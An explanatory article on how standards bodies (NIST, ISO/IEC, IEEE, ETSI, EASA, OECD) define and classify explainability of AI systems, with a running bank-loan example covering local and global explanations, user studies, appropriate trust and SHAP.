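# Explainability in AI Standards: What Explanations Are For and How They Are Classified

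## What standards mean by explainability

Explainability is the property of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that lets people understand the reasons for its behaviour. Demand for it is strongest when a system's output affects someone's life, as with a medical diagnosis, a loan or a recommended jail sentence. Since 2021, several standards bodies and one US government agency have published documents on what explanations of AI systems are for, what kinds there are, and how to produce and check them. These documents use the same terms but sometimes define them differently. "Explainability" and "transparency" each have more than one official definition, so a bank could meet one definition of a term and fail another.

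### Models and systems

Suppose a bank uses software to decide on personal loans. An applicant uploads payslips and bank statements, and a document reader extracts their income, existing debts and missed payments. A scoring model, which the bank trained on its own past loans, uses those figures to estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that the applicant will repay. The software compares this score with an approval threshold, say 0.80. It also applies policy rules that hold whatever the score, such as refusing anyone under 18. A human reviewer then looks at the file and can overturn the result. One applicant scores 0.74, so the software refuses the loan, and the reviewer lets the refusal stand.

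The document reader and the scoring model are AI models, meaning trained components that turn an input into a prediction, a score or a piece of text. The AI system is the whole product, which here means both models plus the threshold, the rules, the reviewer's screen and the logs. The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022) gives looser but compatible definitions. It defines a model as a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation" of something, and an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs, such as forecasts or decisions, in pursuit of objectives that people have set. In the example, the scoring model produced the 0.74, which the system then turned into a refusal. With a threshold of 0.70, the same score would have led to an approval.

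### Standards, specifications, guides and reports

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) work through technical committees, in which member countries' national standards bodies take part. Their joint AI subcommittee is SC 42. A full standard is a text that such a committee has agreed on and the member bodies have approved. It can contain requirements or only a shared vocabulary. A technical specification has different approval criteria, and ISO and IEC generally use one where practice has not yet settled. A guide from IEEE, the engineers' professional association, suggests good practice without setting requirements. A report offers analysis and proposals.

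Most of these documents are voluntary, including those with strict wording. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, uses "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation, and its drafting rules forbid "must" except in quotations. But a "shall" binds an organisation only if it has chosen to follow the document or if a contract or regulator requires it to.

The series starts with *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It proposes that an explainable system should give reasons, that these should be accurate and understandable to their audience, and that the system should operate only under the conditions its designers intended. IEEE issued its transparency standard, 7001, the same year. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger,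 2026) cites that standard and the EU's AI Act as evidence that the need for explainability standards is recognised. After the ISO/IEC vocabulary was published, IEEE (2024) issued a guide to the methods of explainable AI (XAI).

Three more documents came out in 2025. The first was ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025). In September, ISO/IEC (2025) published TS 6254, which covers explainability in more detail than any other document in the group. In November, ISO/IEC (2025) published ISO/IEC 12792, a companion standard on transparency.

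| Document | Date | Publisher | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST IR 8312 | September 2021 | NIST, by Phillips and colleagues | Report | Propose four principles for explainable AI systems |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | 2021 | IEEE | Standard | Bring transparency into intelligent systems |
| ISO/IEC 22989:2022 | July 2022 | ISO/IEC | International Standard | Fix common terms and concepts for AI |
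| IEEE 2894-2024 | February 2024 (approval) | IEEE | Guide | Describe types of XAI method, where each applies, and how to evaluate them |
| ETSI TS 104 224 | March 2025 | ETSI | Technical specification | Set out steps by which designers give assurance of explicability and transparency |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 | September 2025 | ISO/IEC | Technical specification | Match approaches and methods to what different people want from explanations |
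| ISO/IEC 12792:2025 | November 2025 | ISO/IEC | International Standard | Classify the information that people may need about an AI system |

TS 6254 costs 204 Swiss francs (ISO/IEC, 2025). The free sample contains the 30 definitions, the overview, the opening of the clause on stakeholders' objectives, and the full table of contents. Only the headings are public for the classification of methods (clause 8) and the catalogue of methods (clause 9).

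### Two definitions from one subcommittee

SC 42 has defined explainability twice. The 2022 vocabulary, which ETSI reproduces, defines it as a system's capacity to "express important factors" behind its results in terms humans can understand. The newer ISO/IEC TS 6254 defines it as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons" for the system's behaviour. TS 6254 still relies on the vocabulary for its basic terms and copies its definition of an AI system word for word, but it gives explainability a new definition.

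Changing the verb from "express" to "enable" widens the concept. A system that expresses factors produces something, such as a sentence, a chart or a list of reasons in a refusal letter, but a system can enable comprehension without producing any of these. ISO/IEC therefore distinguish an explanation, the result of putting reasons into a form people can understand, from an interpretation, the result of a person understanding them. People can reach an interpretation from an explanation, or directly from observation without the reasons being explicitly expressed.

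If the bank's scoring model is a short table of points, a risk analyst can read it, see that missed payments deduct more points than anything else, and work out why the applicant fell short without anyone explaining it. The 2025 definition plainly covers this case. Whether the 2022 definition does is arguable, because saying that the table itself "expresses" the factors stretches the verb. The wider 2025 definition also covers analysis and visualisation tools that a developer runs on a model, which ISO/IEC explicitly include.

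The words "a given human audience" make explainability depend on the audience. The same loan system can be explainable to a risk analyst but not to an applicant, so a supplier's claim that a product is "explainable" is incomplete unless the supplier specifies the audience. The 2022 definition refers only to "humans", which allows a supplier to test an explanation only on its own engineers.

The newer definition also changes what people are supposed to understand, from the factors that influenced a result to the system's behaviour. TS 6254 defines behaviour as any observable effect of the process by which a system reaches decisions. This includes a single refusal as well as a statistical pattern across all the bank's refusals, such as a lower approval rate for one group of applicants. The "reasons" for behaviour can be rationales (what a decision was actually based on) or justifications (what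 would have been enough to reach it). The newer definition is more permissive in this respect, because a justification need not identify anything that influenced the result.

Because of these differences, a contract or tender clause that asks for "explainability as defined by ISO/IEC" is ambiguous unless it names the document. ETSI's specification and TS 6254 appeared six months apart, and a supplier can cite either for a different definition.

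Academic work has not produced a universally applicable definition either, according to Leue and colleagues. They compare four earlier definitions and derive their own from three of them. In it, an explanation is information that helps a representative *R* of a target group understand a matter *X*, in a context *C* and with a goal *θ*. For the loan, *X* is the refusal, *R* a typical applicant, *C* the setting in which the applicant receives the letter, and *θ* perhaps knowing whether to apply again. A bare demand for "an explanation" leaves all four open. The definition also allows one system to explain another, so a separate tool could produce the bank's refusal letters.

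### Interpretability

ISO/IEC use "explainability" as the umbrella term in TS 6254. They acknowledge that some people call this concept "interpretability" and reserve "explainability" for something else, but they don't distinguish between the two because they want the guidance to be useful for complying with regulations, whichever term a regulation uses.

NIST distinguishes explainability from interpretability in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, which is a voluntary framework for organisations that build or use AI. Explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, while interpretability concerns the meaning of its output given the system's purpose. Transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability "why" it made the decision and what that means to the user.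 If a bank's system refuses a loan application, for example, a log entry recording the refusal, its date and a score of 0.74 provides transparency. An account of how the model combined debts and missed payments to reach that score provides explainability. A statement that the applicant's debts are too high, relative to income, for the bank to expect repayment provides interpretability.

The split is a useful reminder that a correct description of a mechanism can fail to help its reader understand it. But the two categories are hard to keep separate. NIST recommends addressing risks to interpretability by describing why a system made a particular prediction, and most people, and certainly ISO/IEC, would call that description an explanation. Two years earlier, Phillips and colleagues at NIST had used "explanation" for any evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process,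 which covers both of the later categories. The same refusal letter could therefore count as evidence of interpretability in an assessment based on NIST's framework and as evidence of explainability in one based on TS 6254.

NIST's wording on explainability may change. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a revision is in progress, and in July 2025 the White House asked for changes on misinformation, diversity policy and climate change, but not on explainability. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 ("SI" for super intelligence), for public comment.

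### Transparency and explicability

TS 6254 excludes transparency from explainability. For ISO/IEC, transparency means that relevant stakeholders get appropriate information about a system, such as its limitations, data sources or design assumptions. A bank can publish all of that without explaining to the applicant why the score was 0.74. It can also give a clear reason for one refusal while disclosing little about where the training data came from.

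This definition has also changed. The 2022 vocabulary required only that information be made *available*, but TS 6254 changed this to *communicated* and recorded the change in a source note. A technical file that the bank will send to anyone who asks probably meets the first definition but does not obviously meet the second. The newer standard on transparency keeps "made available" in its section on the concept of transparency, although its introduction describes stakeholders *receiving* the information. Its European edition, CEN/CLC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), has the same text as the international one. (CEN and CENELEC are European standards organisations. Their members had to give the text the status of a national standard by May 2026. This duty does not apply to companies.) ISO/IEC 12792 sorts information by whether it concerns the system's context, the system, its models or its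 datasets. It also treats some disclosures, such as releasing proprietary source code, as inappropriate.

In NIST's report, Phillips and colleagues count evidence about a system's "process" as a kind of explanation, and the process includes documentation and information about training data. A data sheet for the scoring model is therefore an explanation by NIST's definition, whereas ISO/IEC would class it under transparency.

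ETSI uses the term "explicability", which it treats as interchangeable with "explainability" but prefers because, it says, "explainability" is not commonly accepted in UK English. The definitions suggest a difference in meaning as well. ETSI defines explicability as a property of an *action*, meaning that someone can account for the action or understand it, and glosses it as "show your working". It defines transparency as openness to inspection with nothing hidden, which is much stricter than appropriate information for relevant people, though ETSI adds that it does not intend this to affect intellectual property protections.

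Much of what ETSI asks for under explicability is record-keeping. The documentation has to state the system's purpose in terms a layperson can follow, the source and role of each kind of data, and who is liable for correcting errors. A method for judging data quality is only "strongly recommended". While the system runs, it has to log selected events in enough detail to identify what triggered them. ETSI mentions technical methods for analysing a model's decisions as a complement to these records, whereas the longest clause in TS 6254 is about methods. A bank that followed ETSI closely could probably reconstruct who and what took part in the refusal, but it might still need other tools to work out why the score was low.

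The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation whose AI principles many governments have endorsed. Its *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* narrows the audience for explanations to the people affected by an outcome. They should be able to understand how the system reached it and, if it harms them, to challenge it.

### Black boxes, and two routes to understanding

ISO/IEC call a model intrinsically interpretable if its own structure or content represents its criteria and decision process in an intelligible way. Access to the model's parameters is not enough. A bank could print out the millions of parameters in its neural network, but nobody could follow the decision from the printout. With a short points table, a clerk can add up an applicant's points mentally and get the model's answer, an ability that ISO/IEC call simulatability. Phillips and colleagues call such models "self-interpretable"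 and treat the model itself as the explanation. Their standard examples are decision trees and regression models.

The other route is post hoc explanation, which involves analysing a model after it has been trained. An analyst might resubmit the refused application with one fewer missed payment and see how much the score changes. Phillips and colleagues point out that many such methods require no knowledge of a model's inner workings, as long as someone can choose its inputs and read its outputs. The resulting explanation can cover one decision or the whole model. Analysts use post hoc methods mostly for illegible models, but the methods also work on legible ones. Both routes can involve the same kind of model. For example, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted into a probability) may be the bank's actual scoring model or a simple approximation that an analyst has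 fitted to a more complex one.

"Black box" is the popular name for a model that people cannot understand, and ISO/IEC split it into two terms. A *closed box* is a system or model that gives access only to its outputs. An *opaque box* is one that lacks intrinsic interpretability. A model can be one without being the other. If the bank rents a points table from a credit bureau that returns only scores, the model is closed but not opaque, and the bureau could solve the problem by sharing the table. A large neural network that the bank trained itself is opaque but not closed. More access would not help, so the bank has to analyse the model or replace it. A rented neural network that returns only scores is both, which limits the analyst to methods that work from inputs and outputs.

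These terms can mean different things in different documents. Phillips and colleagues also use "closed-box", but as a substitute for "black-box", so in their report it can describe a model that ISO/IEC would call opaque.

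## Who needs explanations, and for what

### Three objectives

People want explanations of AI systems for different purposes, and an explanation that serves one can be useless for another. ISO/IEC TS 6254 gives three examples of what explainability can help people do: identify the causes of an incorrect decision, ensure that the system made a decision for the right reasons, and strengthen their confidence in the system.

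Suppose the bank's document reader misread a debt of €2,000 as €20,000. The scoring model then worked correctly on a false figure, and the bank needs an explanation that traces the incorrect refusal back to the misread document. Checking the reasons matters even when the decision is correct. The model might refuse an applicant who would have defaulted, but base the refusal only on the district they live in. The bank's accuracy statistics would not reveal this, because the refusal would count as a success.

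Both of these objectives need a rationale, which states what the system actually based its decision on. A justification is not enough, because it could cite the applicant's debts when the district determined the outcome. But a justification may work very well for strengthening confidence. A reviewer who reads that the debts alone were enough for a refusal will probably feel more confident in the system, whether or not the debts affected the decision.

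The objective of strengthening confidence also does not fit easily with the overall purpose that ISO/IEC give for explainability, which is to *evaluate* whether a system is trustworthy. They define trustworthiness as the ability to meet people's expectations in a verifiable way. An evaluation may find that a system is not trustworthy, and a good explanation of such a system should lower confidence in it.

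### Ten roles

ISO/IEC then describe the objectives of ten kinds of stakeholder, using roles from their 2022 vocabulary. The table applies these roles to the loan example and gives a question each stakeholder might want an explanation to answer. The role assignments and questions are illustrative.

| Role | In the loan example | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| AI user | The bank's reviewer | Should I overturn this refusal? |
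| AI developer | The team that trained the scoring model | Why does the model misjudge self-employed applicants? |
| AI product or service provider | The company that sells the loan software | Can we show that the product meets lending law? |
| AI platform provider | The cloud company whose tools the team used for training | What explanation tools do our customers need? |
| AI system integrator | The contractor who connected the model to the policy rules | Did the model or a rule cause this refusal? |
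| Data provider | A credit bureau | Did an error in our records affect the score? |
| AI evaluator | The team that tests the system before launch | Does it reach correct decisions for bad reasons? |
| AI auditor | An outside firm that checks compliance | Do the records support the reasons the bank gives? |
| AI subject | The applicant | Is this a mistake, and if not, what can I change? |
| Relevant authorities | The financial regulator | Does the bank treat applicants lawfully? |

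The roles overlap, as ISO/IEC acknowledge. A bank that builds its own system is developer, provider and user at once. ISO/IEC's own example describes a loan applicant as an "end user", though an applicant who never operates the system fits "AI subject" better. (IEEE's transparency standard, 7001, has its own stakeholder groups.)

ISO/IEC describe three typical objectives that AI users have for explanations. Users want reassurance that the system's decisions are appropriate and that relying on it will not harm anyone. They want to be able to justify their own actions to others. They also sometimes want to learn about the subject itself, as when a biologist analyses health data and discovers new causes of a known illness.

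One person can have several of these needs. ISO/IEC give the example of a judge with access to a tool that scores defendants' risk before a bail decision. The judge first has to decide whether to use the tool at all, which depends on how it performs across many cases. Later, the judge needs to know how far to rely on a particular defendant's score. A doctor might want one explanation to decide whether to overrule an unusual diagnosis, and another to tell the patient about a serious illness.

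### What the audience can do

Someone's job title only roughly indicates what explanation they need. ISO/IEC argue that how useful an explanation is depends heavily on the action its recipient will take. Developers can change the system or decide not to deploy it, so they benefit from explanations of its inner workings or how it was built. If the scoring model misjudges self-employed people because their income varies from month to month, developers can add a feature that averages income over a year.

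The applicant can't add a feature to the model, but they can change some of its inputs, such as their debts, though not others, such as their age. An explanation of the model's internals would probably confuse them, and even if they understood it, it might not suggest anything they could do. ISO/IEC therefore recommend emphasising what the person can understand and control. They say that several influential paths often lead from input to output, and that an explanation can pick the ones that run through inputs the person controls. Such an explanation can favour comprehension and control "over faithfulness to the inner-workings of the system".

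How far that concession is justified depends on what the applicant wants to do. Suppose an analyst finds that any one of three changes would have raised the applicant's score from 0.74 to the threshold of 0.80: two fewer missed payments, four more years of credit history, or €3,000 less debt. The missed payments lowered the score most, but the applicant can't undo them or quickly build a longer credit history. The bank therefore writes that the application would have succeeded with €3,000 less debt. This is true, and it is more useful to someone who wants to reapply than a ranking of every factor.

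Now suppose the document reader had counted two missed payments that never happened. The letter is about debt, so the applicant has no reason to check their payment record, where the mistake is. They might repay €3,000 to make up for the bank's error. An applicant who wants to challenge a refusal needs to see the factors that mattered most, including those that look unchangeable, because they can have a false record corrected. Neither the bank nor the applicant knows in advance which records are false, so the bank can't reliably select the inputs "under the applicant's control".

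The bank might also cite debt because it is the easiest factor to explain, even when the model gave it almost no weight. The applicant would then repay the €3,000 and score 0.74 again. This explanation would fail ISO/IEC's own criterion because it gives the applicant no control. The argument for favouring comprehension therefore supports short explanations that omit true factors, more strongly for reapplying than for appealing, but not explanations that name the wrong factor.

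Phillips and colleagues at NIST reach a similar position. They treat accuracy and understandability as separate principles, but let the amount of detail vary with the audience. A neuroscientist can explain a finding accurately to a colleague in technical detail, to an undergraduate in outline, and to their parents in yet another way.

### Purpose and style

Phillips and colleagues describe explanations by their purpose and their style. Purpose is the reason someone asks for an explanation, or the question they want answered. A system's builder may want to debug a model, while a regulator may want to know whether it meets a requirement. Style is how the explanation is delivered, and its three elements are the level of detail, the degree of interaction, and the format.

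Explanations range in detail from a single line in an alert to a full report. They can be graphical, such as a chart of factors, verbal (written or spoken), or alarms. From the pitch of a siren, people can learn what is wrong with a machine even if they weren't paying attention to it, which isn't possible with a written report.

Phillips and colleagues give the example of a message from the US National Weather Service, "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" "Take Action" is the alert and "Tornado Warning" is the explanation. The explanation is short because people have to understand it at once and take shelter. By some measures it is a poor one, since it omits why forecasters expect a tornado. Phillips and colleagues add that a little more information might help with people who ignore warnings after too many false alarms. An engineer debugging a system needs more detail and will spend time reading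 a long, technical explanation.

For interaction, Phillips and colleagues distinguish three degrees:

- A *declarative* explanation answers a fixed question, as when the bank sends every refused applicant a list of reasons.
- In a *one-way interaction*, the person chooses the question. The bank might offer a web page where applicants enter a lower debt and see the new score.
- In a *two-way interaction*, the system can also question the person, for example by asking whether they want to appeal or reapply, and then suggest something else to look at.

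In 2021 the authors wrote that they knew of no two-way interactions, but chatbots built on large language models (systems trained on large amounts of text to generate text) now ask clarifying questions, rephrase answers for different readers and suggest further questions. A bank could add one to its loan system today, so that an applicant who doesn't know what "debt-to-income ratio" means could ask.

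The chatbot's access determines what it can truthfully explain. If it has only the refusal letter, it can rephrase the letter, but anything it adds about the scoring model is a guess. If it can run the scoring model, it can resubmit the application with €3,000 less debt and report the result. A fluent answer looks much the same in both cases. Conversational systems have largely solved the problem of style, but their explanations still need to be checked against the system that made the decision.

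Interactive explanations also make an older risk more serious. Phillips and colleagues warned that several explanations, each harmless alone, could together reveal proprietary details of a system, and they named two-way interaction as one way this could happen. A letter from a bank answers only one question, but a competitor could ask hundreds of questions of a chatbot that runs the bank's scoring model and use the answers to work out how the bank scores applicants.

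### In operation and afterwards

In aviation, these differences between audiences have led to two separate sets of objectives. A concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives companies an early view of what the agency may expect before it approves machine learning in safety-related systems. Issue 02 of the paper defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with the right level of detail and "with appropriate timing". The definition in TS 6254 does not mention timing. A pilot may need an explanation within seconds, whereas a day's delay hardly matters to a loan applicant.

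*Operational explainability* is for the people who work with the system, such as flight crews and air traffic controllers. EASA expects it to help them anticipate what the system will do, understand its actions and build trust in it. *Development and post-operational explainability* is for the engineers who build a system, the authorities who certify it, and the maintenance staff and accident investigators who work out what it did. EASA groups designers with accident investigators, though they work at opposite ends of a system's life, because both want a very detailed view of its inner workings. For example, they need to trace how inputs lead to outputs or find the conditions in which the model performs badly.

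Unlike designers, investigators may have to explain a system's behaviour after the aircraft has crashed. EASA therefore expects the applicant to provide a way of recording the data needed to explain that behaviour afterwards. For accident investigation, the recording should allow investigators to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, and to identify when communication or cooperation between the system and its user got worse. If the system is airborne, the data should be on a memory medium that can survive a crash. Similarly, a bank that wants to be able to explain a refusal a year later must decide in advance to keep the application data as the model received them and the version of the model that scored them.

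The need for operational explanations grows as the system takes on more authority. EASA calls a system Level 1 if it assists a person who makes all the decisions, and Level 2 if it can select and carry out actions while a person oversees and can override it. As systems act more on their own, users become less aware of the logic behind those actions, and explanations are supposed to make up for this. EASA proposes five attributes for assessing explanations: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. EASA also wants the system to estimate its confidence in its output and include the estimate in explanations where needed.

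None of this is binding yet. Issue 02 of the concept paper dates from March 2024, according to *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, which it presents as its response to the EU's AI Act. It proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026, with comments open until 12 August (EASA, 2026). According to a blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the new draft keeps the split between operational and development explainability and also covers advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. If nobody is present, operational explanations have no audience during the flight, and the records kept for investigators presumably matter more.

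### How to measure understanding

Finding out whether explanations meet any of these objectives requires testing them on people. A system satisfies Phillips and colleagues' "meaningful" principle if the intended recipients understand its explanations. The explanations don't have to be true to satisfy this principle, because a separate principle, explanation accuracy, covers that. What people find meaningful depends on their prior knowledge and psychological differences, and it changes as they gain experience. For example, a refusal letter that new applicants find clear might irritate an experienced mortgage broker.

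Human experts do not set a high standard for AI explanations to meet. Phillips and colleagues compare AI explanations with those that forensic scientists give to juries, and ask whether jurors reach the conclusion the scientist intended and whether they agree with each other about what it was. They cite a review by Jackson and colleagues, which found that most types of explanation from forensic scientists were misleading or prone to confusion. A bank could run the same check on its letters by asking a hundred people what the applicant should do next, then seeing whether their answers match each other and the one the bank meant.

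A stricter measure is simulatability, the ability to work out a system's output mentally, as the clerk can with a short points table. Phillips and colleagues add that people should be able to do this in a reasonable amount of time. Researchers test it in two ways, which the NIST report takes from a study by Hase and Bansal. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and predicts the output. For example, they might see an applicant's income, debts and missed payments, and predict whether the bank's system will approve the loan. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input and its output, and predicts the output after a particular change to the input. They might learn that the system refused this applicant, and predict whether it would still refuse if the applicant had €3,000 less debt. If people predict better with an explanation than without it, they have learned something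 about the system from it.

The counterfactual version suits the applicant better, because they want to know the effect of a change. The forward version suits the reviewer, who should be able to notice when a decision is unusual for the system. But someone can predict a system's decisions perfectly without knowing whether they are any good. To test whether people can tell, researchers have them do a real task using the system's output, with or without an explanation, and measure their accuracy and speed.

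### What user studies found

An experiment on apartment prices shows that these measures can give different results. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants saw details of apartments and had help from a model that estimated their prices. The models gave identical predictions but used either two features or eight, and only some participants could see how the model calculated its estimate. Participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

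People who could see inside a model with only two features were better at guessing its predictions. But Phillips and colleagues report from the same study that people could sometimes simulate a less transparent model more closely than a more transparent one, perhaps because of information overload. Seeing the model's workings did not make participants follow its predictions more closely, and it made them worse at detecting and correcting its large mistakes. Showing reviewers how a model works may therefore not help them catch its errors.

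*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) tested how explanations affect people's decisions. Participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones, a task on which unaided people do little better than chance and the model did much better. Explanations without the model's prediction improved people's accuracy slightly, while showing them the prediction improved it by more than 20% in relative terms. When people could see the prediction, adding an explanation led to about the same accuracy as adding a plain statement that the model performed well. This suggests that the explanations worked partly by persuading people to defer to the model, which helped because the model was accurate. The same explanations might have done harm with a worse model.

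Some explanations help people understand a system. Phillips and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anderson and colleagues explained the actions of a reinforcement learning agent (a program that learns by trial and error) to people with no training in AI. They compared no explanation, each of two techniques separately, and both together. People were most accurate when given both. But this benefit may depend heavily on the method and the task. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) compared several explanation methods and found clear evidence of improvement in very few cases. People's ratings of an explanation also did not predict how much it helped them.

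Phillips and colleagues list both subjective measures, including an Explanation Satisfaction Scale, and performance tests as ways to evaluate explanations. A bank can cheaply and easily add a satisfaction survey to its refusal letters. But if Hase and Bansal's result about ratings is right, a high score means that people liked the letter and is little evidence that they can now predict the system's behaviour.

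These experiments all predate conversational explanation and mostly used fixed explanations of fairly simple models. A chatbot might explain things better, because people can ask about whatever confuses them. It might also be more persuasive, which would help or harm people depending on whether it was right.

### Confidence and appropriate trust

More confidence, ISO/IEC's third objective, isn't always better. EASA warns that operators may trust a system's outputs too much as well as too little. A bank should want *appropriate* trust, where the reviewer accepts the system's correct decisions and overturns its mistakes.

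Average figures can hide the difference. Suppose the reviewer sees 100 files, 10 of which the system has decided wrongly. Without explanations, the reviewer overturns 6 of the 10 wrong decisions but also 9 of the 90 correct ones, which leaves 13 files wrong. With explanations, the reviewer feels more confident in the system and overturns only 1 wrong decision and 1 correct one, which leaves 10. The bank could announce that explanations raised both confidence and accuracy, even though the reviewer now misses 9 of the 10 mistakes and the bank would get the same number of wrong results with no reviewer.

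ISO/IEC seem aware of the problem, since they make the stakeholders' objectives subject to an annex on concerns and limitations. In a March 2025 draft (ISO/IEC, 2025), the annex's headings include "excessive persuasion", considerations for trust, and information overload, which may also have affected the participants in the apartment experiment. A heading under persuasion covers how it interacts with differences in expertise. An applicant who knows nothing about credit scoring may be unable to tell a sound explanation from a merely convincing one, whereas a risk analyst can test the explanation.

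Four further headings concern cognitive biases that could plausibly affect the reviewer. With *confirmation bias*, a reviewer who already distrusts the applicant notices the missed payments in the explanation and overlooks the steady income. *Over-interpretation* might mean reading a small difference between two factors as significant. *Misinterpretation* might mean taking "debt lowered the score" as a claim that debt causes people to default. The fourth, "abhor a vacuum", presumably refers to people's habit of filling gaps. If the explanation gives no reason for the missed payments, the reviewer may assume one, such as carelessness, and then treat it as if it were in the file.

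All of these errors can happen even when the explanation is accurate, so checking explanations for accuracy won't prevent them. The bank has to test how its reviewers use explanations, and it should count their mistakes separately for the system's wrong decisions and its correct ones. In the example above, this would have shown that the share of wrong decisions the reviewer caught fell from 60% to 10%.

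EASA comes closer than ISO/IEC to stating the right objective, even though it also lists building trust among the purposes of explanations. It treats explainability as one of many influences on trust, along with the user's training, their past experience with the system and the system's predictability. It also points out that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not increase the user's trust. If a pilot reads such a warning and takes over, the explanation has served its purpose even though the pilot now trusts the system less.

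## Explaining one decision or the whole model

A reviewer deciding whether to overturn a refusal needs a *local* explanation, which covers why the model gave that applicant a score of 0.74. A regulator is more likely to want a *global* explanation, which covers how the model scores applicants in general. Local and global explanations of the same model can seem to contradict each other even when both are correct.

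### Where the definitions draw the line

ISO/IEC call an explanation local if it "describes how a single model prediction was determined", and global if it "describes how model predictions are determined". The first definition uses the past tense and the second the present, so a local explanation concerns a prediction the model has already made, while a global one also covers predictions it has yet to make. According to a note, global explanations give an understanding of the model's "typical operation", so they can leave out rare cases. The note's example is a list of the rules or features that determine the model's outputs.

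Both definitions refer to predictions by a *model*, although TS 6254 defines explainability as a property of an AI *system*. Strictly, then, a local explanation accounts for the score of 0.74 but not for the threshold that turned it into a refusal.

Phillips and colleagues at NIST define the two types differently: a local explanation can cover one decision or "a subset of decisions", and a global post hoc explanation produces a model that approximates the opaque one. This definition of a global explanation is narrower than the ISO/IEC definition and NIST's own examples. They count a chart of how the average score changes with debt as a global explanation, but the chart can't be used to score an application. ETSI mentions the distinction in one sentence, saying that some methods provide global explanations and others explain individual decisions.

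NIST and ISO/IEC classify explanations for groups differently. Suppose the bank's developers want to know why the model gives low scores to 400 self-employed applicants. For Phillips and colleagues, an explanation covering all 400 is local. For ISO/IEC it isn't local, because it covers more than one prediction, and it is global only if the term is read loosely, because it doesn't describe how the model typically works. Yet TS 6254 counts "a relationship among multiple decisions" as behaviour, so explainability is supposed to cover such patterns. The difference could matter in a contract, because a supplier who promises "local explanations" could meet NIST's definition with one standard text for each type of customer when the bank expected one for each applicant. A contract should therefore state which predictions an explanation has to cover.

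Some methods produce explanations of this in-between kind. An *anchor* is an if-then rule built around one applicant, such as "if someone has at least four missed payments and owes more than €10,000, the model refuses them". The rule explains that applicant's refusal, but it also applies to everyone else who fits it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, describe two measures of such a rule. Coverage is the share of all applicants who fit the rule, and precision is the share of those who get the same decision as the original applicant.

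### A readable model gives both

With a readable model, the same numbers can provide both kinds of explanation. Suppose the bank's scoring model is a logistic regression with three inputs: the number of missed payments *m*, the years of credit history *h*, and the debt *d* in thousands of euros. It first computes a weighted sum *z* and then converts it into a probability *p* of repayment:

$$z = 2.85 - 0.18\,m + 0.09\,h - 0.12\,d, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

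The coefficients are a global explanation. Each missed payment lowers *z* by 0.18 for every applicant. For a local explanation, an analyst puts one applicant's values into the model. For an applicant with five missed payments, six years of history and €12,000 of debt, *z* is 1.05 and *p* is 0.74.

The analyst also needs to compare the applicant with a baseline to work out how much each input contributed. Suppose the average applicant has one missed payment, ten years of history and €9,000 of debt, which gives a *z* of 2.49. The refused applicant's *z* is 1.44 lower. Missed payments account for 0.72 of the difference (four more than average, at 0.18 each), and credit history and debt account for 0.36 each. Each contribution is the input's coefficient multiplied by the applicant's difference from the average. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives this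 product as the SHAP value of a feature in a linear model. SHAP is the first method described below.

The local and global explanations can still differ. An applicant with exactly €9,000 of debt gets a contribution of zero from debt, however large its coefficient is. The bank could truthfully tell this applicant that debt is an important factor in its model, but that would not explain their score. The coefficients also apply to *z*, not to the probability, so one fewer missed payment raises the refused applicant's probability by about three percentage points but the average applicant's by only about one.

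Phillips and colleagues make the same general point about self-interpretable models, which serve as their own global explanations and give a local explanation when someone traces an input through them. This may be why TS 6254's table of contents divides only post hoc methods into local and global.

### Three ways to explain a single score

If the scoring model is a large neural network, nobody can tell from its parameters how much each input contributed to a prediction. People commonly use three post hoc methods to explain individual predictions.

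**SHAP** (Shapley additive explanations) divides the gap between the applicant's score and the average score among the features. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. To find the contribution of debt, the software works as follows:

1. It picks some of the other features, say income and missed payments, and keeps the applicant's values for those. It fills in all remaining features, including debt, with values from other applicants, and averages the resulting scores.
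2. It repeats this with the applicant's own debt kept as well, and notes how much the average changes.
3. It does the same for every possible selection of other features and takes a weighted average of the changes.

If *f* is the model, *x* the applicant and *J* the set of features kept, the average in step 1 is *v*(*J*), and the contribution of feature *j* among *d* features is

$$v(J) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_J, X_{\text{rest}})\big], \qquad \phi_j = \sum_{J \not\ni j} \frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(J\cup\{j\}) - v(J)\big)$$

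With these weights, $\phi_j$ is the average change in the expected score when feature *j* is revealed, if the applicant's features are revealed one at a time in random order. With 17 features there are 131,072 possible sets, so the software usually estimates the values.

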